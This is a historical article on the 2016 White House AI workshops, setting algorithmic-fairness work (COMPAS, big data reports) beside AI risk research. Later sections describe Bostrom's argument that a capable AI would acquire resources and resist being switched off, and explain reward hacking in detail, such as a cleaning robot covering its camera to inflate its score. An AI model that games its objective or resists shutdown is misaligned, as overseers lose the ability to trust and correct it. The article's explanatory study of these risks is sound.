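# The 2016 Obama White House workshops and reports on artificial intelligence: AI ethics and AI risk before the same government audience

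## The White House science office and the two research communities before May 2016

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted five public workshops on artificial intelligence and received 161 written responses to its request for public comment. On 12 October the government published the resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the October report), which made 23 recommendations. Two groups of researchers raised concerns with officials that year. AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems already in use. AI risk researchers study how highly capable future AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The two groups rarely met. Both sets of concerns reached the same officials and appeared in one report because OSTP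 asked about AI in general, which covered topics from loan decisions to human extinction.

### The offices and their powers

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology. Its director in 2016, John Holdren, also managed the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across executive branch agencies. In May 2016 the NSTC set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee), which wrote the October report. Ed Felten, a computer scientist serving as deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Education and the Central Intelligence Agency, and from seven offices of the president's own staff, including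 the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy inside the White House.

None of these bodies makes law, and their recommendations are not binding. The AI subcommittee drafted the October report, the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred, and each agency then decided for itself what to do. The subcommittee's list of what the government could do about AI began with convening conversations and helping to set the agenda for public debate. The list also included monitoring the safety and fairness of applications, adapting existing regulation and funding research, but much of that was up to regulators and Congress, and OSTP could only ask them to act. A research community therefore stood to gain fairly modest benefits from OSTP's attention. Its problem might be named in an official document and perhaps receive some federal research money.

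### Discrimination by algorithm, 2014 to 2016

AI ethics researchers had a head start of about two years, partly by accident. In January 2014, in a speech on reforming electronic surveillance, President Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to spend 90 days studying "big data", the analysis of very large collections of information. The main concern was privacy, but PBS reported that civil rights leaders raised an unexpected issue in the White House's meetings. They described employers who used data to map where job applicants lived and then rated them on it.

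During the administration's 90-day review, a coalition of civil rights groups published *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, which called on government and business to protect equal opportunity when using new technologies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a member of the coalition, later reported in *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* (2015) that the administration had acknowledged that the principles informed its review, and that Podesta had called the danger to civil rights protections a "novel finding".

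Podesta's group delivered the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* on 1 May 2014. Its most relevant finding here was that data analysis had the "potential to eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health, education and the marketplace. The group based this on a gap in the law. Under US credit law, a lender who turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them, and they can see the file and correct it. But data companies also sold scores that the credit laws didn't cover. The companies kept what went into these scores secret, so a person harmed by one often had no practical way to find out or object.

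The harm could also occur without bad intent. Podesta's group cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of retailers whose software offered different discounts depending on the customer's location. People in richer areas got bigger discounts, possibly only because poorer neighbourhoods had fewer competing shops. The group recommended that the main federal civil rights and consumer protection agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, acquire enough technical expertise to recognise such effects and draw up a plan for investigating violations of the law. It also recommended that Congress pass a national law on data breaches and strengthen protection of email, but Congress did neither before Obama left office.

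An appendix lists the people and organisations the group consulted. The group met the Leadership Conference, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the American Civil Liberties Union and Robinson & Yu, a small firm working on technology and civil rights. OSTP also co-organised three university conferences. Speakers included Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft, a computer scientist who worked on mathematical definitions of privacy and fairness, and Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, who had studied discrimination in online advertising. danah boyd, the founder of the Data & Society research institute, opened the New York meeting. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who would criticise fears of superintelligence in print in 2016, sat on its closing panel. Podesta addressed all three conferences, and the secretary of commerce spoke at two.

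No institute concerned with AI risk was on the list, which is unsurprising because the review was about data and privacy and nobody had asked about the long-term future of AI. But by the time OSTP turned to AI, its staff already knew many of the people who worried about unfair algorithms. Contact continued after the review, and in October 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Data & Society and New America's Open Technology Institute brought officials, researchers and companies together at a conference in Washington. The president's next budget proposal included $17 million for data science pilots at the National Science Foundation, which the White House expected to help with problems such as discriminatory outcomes.

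Computer scientists also responded to the 2014 report. On 12 December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, in Montreal, alongside one of the field's main annual conferences. Their description of it, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as an answer to the White House's call for technical expertise against discrimination. The organisers wanted to turn a civil rights complaint into problems that programmers could work on. They asked how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay", while keeping it accurate. They also asked which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful and whether an outsider could test a finished classifier for compliance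 with a policy. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had left a data science job in 2011 to study such questions, was delighted that the workshop existed. She wrote in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, that as far as she knew hardly anyone had been paying attention to these questions when she started.

Legal scholars approached the same problem through discrimination law. In the United States, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it to; lawyers call this disparate impact. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. A hiring program that learns from a company's past choices, for example, will also learn the biases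 in them. Another legal scholar, Frank Pasquale, studied the secrecy of consumer scoring, and Podesta's group cited his book *The Black Box Society* when discussing unregulated scores. In 2014, the policy researchers Rieke, Robinson and Yu observed in *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* that computers were increasingly making the decisions that shape people's lives, such as those about jobs, housing and criminal justice, so arguments about civil rights were becoming arguments about how computer systems work.

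In the first week of May 2016 the White House published a second report on the subject, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, DJ Patil, the government's chief data scientist, and Cecilia Muñoz, the president's domestic policy director, wrote it. Their main finding was that basing a decision on data does not make it objective. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*, they traced discrimination to faulty inputs, such as outdated or unrepresentative data, and to the workings of the algorithm itself. They illustrated both with cases from credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice.

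One hiring example from Smith and her colleagues, which appears in Nextgov's *White House* (2016), shows how software can discriminate without anyone intending it to. Suppose a company tells its recruiting software that employees who live close to work tend to stay longer. The software then marks down applicants who live far away. Because where people live is correlated with race and income, the company ends up favouring some groups even though no one mentioned either factor. Smith and her colleagues wanted designers to anticipate such effects, a principle they called "equal opportunity by design".

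They explained in a White House blog post that the report was meant to identify issues and prompt research and action, and that it did not offer remedies. The security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted the post in Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination* (2016). They did call for algorithmic auditing, in which outsiders test a system to see whether it treats people fairly. That passage thrilled O'Neil, who wrote in mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016) that this was what she wanted to do with her life. She also noticed that the case studies were stronger on what could go wrong than on harm already under way. When the AI subcommittee wrote about fairness that autumn, it described its concerns as the same ones the administration had voiced in 2014.

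### AI risk researchers before 2016

AI risk researchers worried about general AI and superintelligence, neither of which existed in 2016. Both differ from narrow AI, the National Science and Technology Council's term for systems that each handle a specific kind of task, such as translating text or recognising objects in photographs. General AI means a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, such as a single machine that could learn to practise law, run a laboratory and manage a household as well as a competent adult. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would outdo the best physicists at physics, the best negotiators at negotiation and the best engineers at designing AI.

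The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of the University of Oxford, gave the worry its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that machine intelligence need not stop at the human level, and that a system good at AI research could help build a better one. He also argued that great intelligence does not guarantee good aims, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal its makers gave it, including a badly worded one. Whatever the goal, the system would usually achieve it better by acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off. On this argument, a mistake in the goal might be impossible to correct afterwards, so people need to work out how to control such a system before they build one.

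Much in this argument depends on speed. If machines improve slowly, people can watch early systems fail and fix them, and the case for acting decades ahead is a good deal weaker. Bostrom had no experiment to point to, because the machines did not exist. An official could find the reasoning persuasive and still have no idea what an agency ought to do about it. (Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities restated part of the worry in terms of ordinary machine learning in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in June 2016.)

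The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, worked on the mathematics of keeping a powerful AI system's goals in line with its makers' intentions. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term survival, including AI. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started in 2014, did more organising than research.

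Its first big event was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), it aimed to bring leading AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify research that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". A researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) helped to organise it and wrote the technical agenda. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon afterwards, the guests included Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. The meeting led to an open letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI. Leading AI researchers in universities and industry signed it, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). An accompanying list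 of research priorities covered economics, law and computer security as well as the control of future systems. On paper at least, there was some common ground with the people who had met in Montreal three weeks earlier.

The organisers admitted no journalists, did not announce the conference until it was over, and allowed nobody to share a speaker's remarks without permission. Those rules make sense if the aim was to get AI scientists to speak frankly about a subject many of them found embarrassing. The public events that OSTP had helped to run in 2014 were nearly the opposite. The subject also still had an image problem outside the field. In the week of the second big data report, a writer for The Next Web (2016) wrote that science fiction had made the risks of a robot takeover well known, but that the more immediate concern was the subtle decisions of badly designed algorithms.

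The best-known approach to a US official about AI risk before 2016 came from Musk, a businessman and donor to the cause rather than a researcher. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that he met privately with Obama in May 2015, explained the danger and suggested regulation. Musk recalled that "Obama got it," but concluded that the president was not going to do anything about it. Musk has also said that this was his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president, and that he spent it on AI regulation rather than promoting his companies. In reporting that statement, Fortune (2023) mentioned a dinner between the two in San Francisco in February 2015, so the date of the meeting is a little uncertain.

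Musk's meeting with Obama came up again in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk told the jury that he had tried to warn Obama, but that AI at the time was "not good enough to seem scary smart", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed the meeting was about AI safety. The evidence for what the two men discussed is Musk's own account. Even if that account is entirely accurate, it describes one conversation with a president who took no action, whereas the civil rights groups had spent two years dealing with the officials and staff who draft White House reports.

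## The May announcement and the workshops in Seattle, Washington and Palo Alto

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten announced on the White House blog that OSTP would co-host four public workshops on AI. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprinted most of his post. Felten wrote that a series of breakthroughs had given the field momentum after years of slow progress, and that AI was gaining influence even though it could still do only narrow, specific tasks. He expected it to help doctors diagnose disease, help teachers adapt lessons to each student and make driving safer, but also to eliminate some jobs. He warned that AI systems could "behave in surprising ways" while people increasingly relied on them to advise on decisions and operate machinery.

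An AI ethics researcher could read loan and sentencing decisions into that warning, and an AI risk researcher could read loss of control into it, though Felten spelled out neither. Reporters were less restrained. Darrow (2016) wrote in Fortune, in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI was either a huge benefit or an invitation to technology to take over the world, depending on who was talking. FedScoop's *White House studying benefits and risks of AI* mentioned Elon Musk's fears for humanity alongside a more down-to-earth caution from Arati Prabhakar, head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Prabhakar had said that the best image recognition systems beat most people on average but made mistakes no human would ever make.

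Felten announced the AI subcommittee in the same post. It would meet for the first time the following week, and its job was to track progress in AI in government, industry and other countries and to help coordinate federal work. Its officials, who would later assess the risks of AI, were also supposed to encourage agencies to use more of it in public services. Felten was especially keen on areas that had seen little technology, such as social welfare and criminal justice.

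### Four workshops or five

Sources disagree about the number of workshops because OSTP co-hosted a session at Stanford University on 23 June that was not in the May plan. The National Science and Technology Council listed all five workshops in October.

| Date (2016) | City | Subject | Hosts alongside OSTP | In the May plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington | Yes |
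| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium | Yes |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University | No |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University | Yes |

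The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) counted five events when it published the public's comments on 6 September, but its request for those comments had still counted four. Ryan Calo, a law professor who helped organise the Seattle workshop, still referred to "four major workshops" the following year in the abstract of a talk, MLconf's *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy* (2017).

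The National Science and Technology Council counted more than 2,000 people in person at the five public events, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research, estimated that about 300 people attended in Washington. Stanford drew a little over 300, and the Seattle workshop took place in a law school courtroom, so most of the 2,000 were probably in Pittsburgh and New York. Government staff also attended separate meetings or conference sessions that the university and association hosts arranged around each workshop, so the public programmes don't show everyone who got to talk to an official.

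### Seattle, 24 May

The University of Washington's law school and its Tech Policy Lab, which Calo co-directed, ran the first workshop. Calo explained its purpose beforehand on local radio, in KNKX's *White House, University of Washington co-host artificial intelligence workshop* (2016). He gave the example of a person on a no-fly list who has no dossier to inspect, because software has combed through a lot of information and produced a likelihood that the person is a problem. "How do you appeal that?" he asked. He added that some people worried about AI running amok or even bearing humans ill will, but that he saw no evidence of it.

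According to the University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016), the afternoon was to open with an overview of AI by Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Panels would follow on decisions made with AI and then on practical matters, such as when the government might trust robots to deliver the mail. The advertised speakers included Calo, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, and the law and policy scholars Jack Balkin of Yale and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley. Felten came with colleagues from OSTP and the National Economic Council. Nobody on the list came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute.

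Boyle (2016) reported in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW* that the audience filled the room. MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016) gives the fullest account of what was said. Etzioni thought it far too early to regulate AI, which in his view worked well only on tidy problems such as board games and motorway driving. He argued that people still did nearly all the work in a machine learning system, so they had to answer for the result and could not use "My robot did it" as an excuse. He also pointed to the harm of going slowly, since hospital errors killed many patients and he believed that better use of AI would save some of them.

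Balkin agreed about human responsibility but concluded, more harshly, that the problem was people using technology to oppress other people in finance, criminal justice and education. Several academics at the workshop supported a legal remedy, the "information fiduciary". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, is legally required to act in good faith towards people who depend on them. Extending that duty to those who collect large amounts of data and use AI could make a developer answerable for training a system on poor data, or for building old prejudices about race, age or gender into it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialised in driverless cars, wanted each company to make a public case that its vehicles were safe and then monitor them for as long as they were in use.

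Robotics Law Journal's *White House leads think-tank on AI* (2016) reports that Crawford cited a recent study of risk scores in criminal sentencing, in which the software had rated black Americans as higher risk than white Americans. This was almost certainly "Machine Bias", which the news organisation ProPublica had published the day before. Crawford argued that secrecy about algorithms was especially serious in courts and schools. She also wanted people to think about privacy for groups as well as individuals.

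Felten told the meeting that the government was "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI". He described the challenge as keeping AI safe, controllable and predictable "as it gets smarter". In the press accounts of the afternoon, this remark by a government official came closest to the AI risk researchers' concern. When the Pentagon's interest in AI came up, Felten acknowledged that autonomous weapons were a real difficulty, but said that most defence work was logistics and intelligence and that treaties already required appropriate human control.

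One workshop speaker compared handing decisions to AI with the way legislatures delegate decisions to administrative agencies, such as environmental regulators. Legislatures do this because the agencies have expertise they lack. In return, the law limits what an agency may decide, subjects its work to oversight and gives the people it affects a right to due process. Other speakers called for a similar theory of accountability for machines. The comparison is useful because this kind of accountability doesn't require anyone to understand every step of the expert's reasoning, which AI specialists at the same workshops warned might be impossible with AI. But an agency can at least be ordered to give its reasons, and an AI system might not be able to. The National Science and Technology Council attributed the comparison only to "one speaker" and did not say where that person spoke. The context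 suggests Washington, Seattle or New York. Seattle is the most likely because it had a panel on government decisions and many law professors among its speakers, but the speaker's identity remains unknown.

### "Machine Bias" and two meanings of fairness

In "Machine Bias", Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner investigated COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Race is not one of the inputs. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. They counted anyone with a medium or high score as "higher risk".

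The program tended to make different errors for black and white defendants. It rated 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not. Among defendants who did reoffend, it gave low scores to 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of black defendants. The gap in scores remained after the reporters adjusted for criminal history, age and sex.

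Northpointe disputed the findings and published a full reply on 8 July, the day after the last workshop. Its researchers argued that a fair score means the same thing regardless of who receives it, and that theirs did. ProPublica's own figures support this claim fairly well. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so the label would not have badly misled a judge about either group.

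Both sides calculated correctly, but they were answering different questions, and the answers differ when one group has a higher rate of recorded reoffending, or base rate, than the other. In the Broward County data, the base rates were about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. In an invented example with similar rates, a tool meets Northpointe's standard perfectly because a high-risk label means a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups, and a low-risk label means a 20% chance in both.

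| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested within two years | 50 | 40 |
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 50 |
| Rearrested after a high-risk label | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Rearrested after a low-risk label | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Not rearrested, but labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Rearrested, but labelled low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

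A harmless person in group A is nearly twice as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless person in group B, even though the labels are equally reliable. If the developer changed the labels in group B until its error rates matched group A's 60% and 10%, the tool would have to label 72 people in group B high risk, and 36 of them would be rearrested. A high-risk label would then mean a 60% chance of rearrest in group A and a 50% chance in group B, which breaks Northpointe's standard.

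Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, reduced the problem to one equation in October 2016:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but get the high-risk label, p is the base rate, v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If two groups have the same v and m but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. For group B above, the terms are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.33. A month earlier, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a more general version for graded scores. They showed that no score can satisfy both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal base rates.

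The proofs don't establish which standard a court should prefer. Someone who fears being locked up needlessly will care most about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a score has reason to want it to mean the same for everyone. The proofs also don't show that the base rates are fair. The records cover people the authorities caught and charged, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will look more likely to reoffend than they are. Speakers at the workshops often used "Machine Bias" as an example, before Northpointe had published its full defence or anyone had proved that the two standards conflict.

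### Washington, 7 June

The second workshop was on AI for social good. Boyle (2016), in *Experts weigh in on the bright side of AI*, introduced it as a change from the usual talk of robot overlords. The organising committee included Felten, his OSTP colleagues Terah Lyons and Jason Schultz, and academic computer scientists. The agenda in the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence For Social Good* (2016) lists panels on cities, the environment, health and public welfare, and keynotes by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Lynn Overmann of OSTP.

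Most of the talks were about systems that worked or nearly did. Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon had developed traffic lights that adjusted to approaching cars and cut travel times by 25% in a trial in part of Pittsburgh. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California used game theory to plan patrols against elephant poachers. Thomas Dietterich, who had attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico the year before, spoke about managing ecosystems.

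The programme covered fairness, mostly through criminal justice. Overmann devoted her keynote to the subject, and Roy Austin of the White House Domestic Policy Council spoke on civil rights and big data. Rayid Ghani of the University of Chicago, whose centre had applied risk scoring to the police themselves, spoke about data science for social good. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the centre's system used complaints, payroll, dispatch and other records to estimate which officers were likely to be involved in misconduct or other "adverse incidents", so that supervisors could step in early. It found 10–20% more of the officers who later had such an incident than the existing warning system did, with 50–60% fewer false alarms.

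Hager wrote the workshop's report with co-authors including Lyons and Schultz. They warned that an opaque algorithm trained on biased data might base its conclusions on "racist or sexist inferences", and they wanted systems whose workings people could inspect. They considered attention to ethical, safety and legal worries about future AI "legitimate", but complained that those worries were drawing attention away from the good AI could already do. The workshop had no panel devoted to the long-term control of AI, as one would expect, since the event was about benefits and a safety workshop was three weeks away.

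### Palo Alto, 23 June

The extra session took place on a Thursday evening during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, a US government event at Stanford where President Obama was due to speak the next morning. The session's chairs were Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering, and Fei-Fei Li, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory. Altman also led one of the session's co-hosts, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project to produce a long series of reports on AI.

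The two hosts had given their views beforehand in Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016). Altman worried that medical AI might benefit only a small fraction of society. Li thought public opinion swung between too much hope and too much fear because few people understood the technology, and she assured readers that "neither the Terminator nor Baymax" (a killer robot and a cuddly one from films) would be moving in next door soon. Neither host thought a single policy could cover every use of AI. Altman said the Food and Drug Administration already had procedures that could cover much of medical AI, while other industries might have to rethink theirs quickly.

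Fifteen speakers from government and universities took part over four hours, according to Stanford Report's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits* (2016). Li asked whether AI would become "the force of destruction or the hope we have for tomorrow" and said much depended on bringing more women into computer science. The discussion of fairness in Palo Alto was thus about who makes AI and who gains from it, and less about wrongful decisions than in Seattle. The coverage presents destruction as a rhetorical question rather than a research problem.

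Barbara Grosz of Harvard said the hundred-year study's first report would look ahead only to 2030 and focus on everyday uses in cities, such as transport, public safety and services in low-income communities, because the group wanted to "ground this study in real life". Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, asked how the government could bring everyone into the conversation, and said the White House would announce on the following Monday a way for anyone to send in their views.

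## The Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, 27–28 June 2016

The workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had the subject closest of the five to the AI risk researchers' concerns. Its title included both "safety" and "control", and according to one attendee, Felten had come up with the idea the previous year. But most speakers were thinking of cars, hospitals and military systems, and the few who talked about superintelligence did so mainly on the day before the official event.

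### A technical Monday and a public Tuesday

Carnegie Mellon held its own technical workshop on Monday 27 June, followed by the public event with OSTP on Tuesday. William Scherlis, a professor of computer science, organised the public event and invited colleagues to both days. In *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, Scherlis (2016) described Monday as the more technical day and offered short talks to people who sent in white papers. The results would inform Tuesday's discussion.

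Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists the speakers. On Monday they included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei of Google Brain (later a founder of the AI company Anthropic) and Andrew Moore, the dean of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. Tuesday's panels had 17 experts, including John Launchbury of the Pentagon's advanced research agency; Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies; and Andrew Grotto, who worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council. Thomas Dietterich, Jeannette Wing of Microsoft and Drew Bagnell of Uber were on later panels.

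None of Tuesday's speakers represented an institute concerned with AI risk. Mallah, the only speaker who did, appeared on Monday, at an event that OSTP did not formally sponsor. The two days were far from completely separate, because Felten spoke on both and shared Monday's opening session with Horvitz. Matheny had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining the government, so at least one senior official in the room knew the AI risk literature well.

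The fullest written account of the talks comes from an attendee who sympathised with AI risk research and wrote up both days for readers who shared that interest. The attendee picked out remarks relevant to controlling advanced AI and warned of this selection bias, which makes the subject look more prominent in the notes than it was at the workshop. The notes match the university's programme on who spoke and in what order, and some surviving slides and other records support the notes on particular talks. The attendee is the only source, however, for the mood of the room and most of the remarks below.

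The attendee estimated that 70 to 100 people were watching at any one time, far fewer than one would expect from the official attendance total for the five workshops.

### What most speakers meant by safety

The organisers' description, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave the example of a driverless car passing through a motorway construction zone on a rainy night. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) added that the car might need to get a human driver's attention and hand over the controls. The organisers expected more trouble from systems that keep learning after release, and still more when they meet other systems that are also learning. They wrote that some experts thought assuring safety mattered more to AI's future than better algorithms did.

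Control here meant that a system does what its owners intend. *Littman Is An Invited Speaker For The White House's Workshop* (Polhemus, 2016) describes the interest of Michael Littman, a Brown University computer scientist on one of the panels, in almost those words. AI risk researchers could have accepted the same definition, but they differed over which systems to worry about and how bad a failure could be.

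Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices write down what a system must do, check that the list of requirements is correct and complete (validation), and then check that the finished system meets it (verification). Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon showed on his slides why machine learning upsets this method. He took the requirement "The car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk" and bracketed "stop", "pedestrians" and "in a crosswalk". In conventional software, an engineer defines each of those terms. A machine-learning system is trained to recognize pedestrians on thousands of labelled photographs, so nobody writes a definition that an inspector could check.

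Wagner's example proved relevant in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A car could have fully met Wagner's requirement and still hit her, because the requirement itself was faulty.

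Moore and Sarah Loos of Google both said that verification is difficult because the number of situations grows much too fast to check one by one. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether a lane marking is missing, combine into more than a billion cases. Moore said engineers can instead test a large random sample of cases or prove mathematically that a whole class of failures cannot happen. A proof covers every case it describes, and attempting one often reveals dangerous cases that nobody had thought of, but Loos said that proofs could take enormous amounts of computing.

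Neither method helps much with an event that the designers left out of their model. Horvitz and Dietterich both discussed these "unknown unknowns" and suggested running several different models, so that one might detect an event that another missed. The attendee's summary of Dietterich's talk is credible because Dietterich (2017) made the same distinction in his slides, *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, with cars, surgical assistants and the power grid among the examples.

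Matheny wanted people to at least be able to audit AI systems by tracing what they had done, even where nobody could fully explain them. He added that intelligence agencies care most about rare, high-stakes events, which provide little data to learn from. No panellist would say that the government should regulate the design of AI. They preferred that it work with developers and set standards for certification.

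### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Six days before his Monday talk, Amodei and five co-authors had released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which connected this kind of engineering to the AI risk researchers' concerns. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system, and sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. A system's objective is the score that its training pushes it to increase. The designer may choose the wrong objective, the right objective may be impractical to check often, or the system may learn badly despite a good objective. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

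| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that its camera cannot detect it |
| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot ask about every object |
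| Bad learning | Unsafe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Bad learning | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory-floor chemicals in an office |

The vase is the simplest case. If the robot earns points only for moving a box across the room, its objective gives the vase no value, and the robot will break it to save a second. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains far too many breakable things to list. A general penalty for changing anything would avoid the need for a list, but a robot with that objective might also try to stop other people from changing things. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. This can also fail, because doing nothing is dangerous for a robot that is carrying something heavy.

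Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. Amodei had seen it in his work on speech recognition. In the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, a podcast from that August, he explained that a recogniser trained on clear American speech did very badly with accents or background noise. According to the paper, the greater danger is that such a system often remains confident when it is wrong, so the person relying on it gets no warning.

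### How reward hacking works

A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the objective it was given but defeats the objective's purpose. This can happen without malice or malfunction.

Suppose the office has ten messes and the robot works for twenty minutes. The designer wants a clean office but cannot measure cleanliness directly, so each minute the robot receives 10 points minus one for every mess its camera detects. A robot that cleans one mess a minute earns 1 point in the first minute, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, then 10 a minute until the end, for a total of 155. A robot that covers its camera at the start leaves all ten messes in place but detects none, so it earns 10 points every minute and finishes with 200.

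During training, the robot tries many behaviours, some of them at random, and the training procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely in future. If the robot ever happens to cover its camera, that behaviour will score higher than actually cleaning, and training will reinforce it. The designer wanted a clean office but rewarded the robot for detecting few messes, and a robot that can affect its own camera can detect few messes without cleaning.

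An obvious fix is to give the robot one point for each mess it cleans up. A robot that cleans only the messes it finds now earns 10 points in ten minutes and nothing after that. But if it spends the remaining ten minutes tipping over bins and cleaning up after itself, at a minute for each step, it finishes with 15. The designer might then try rewarding the robot for the amount of bleach it uses, since thorough cleaning usually takes more bleach, but the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

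Amodei and colleagues argued against blaming the designer each time, because the same few causes keep producing bad objectives. Systems rarely observe everything that matters, more complicated software has more loopholes, and a stand-in measure that works under ordinary conditions can fail when a system optimizes it strongly. They also cited a real case in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many random designs and varies them, to design a circuit that kept time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

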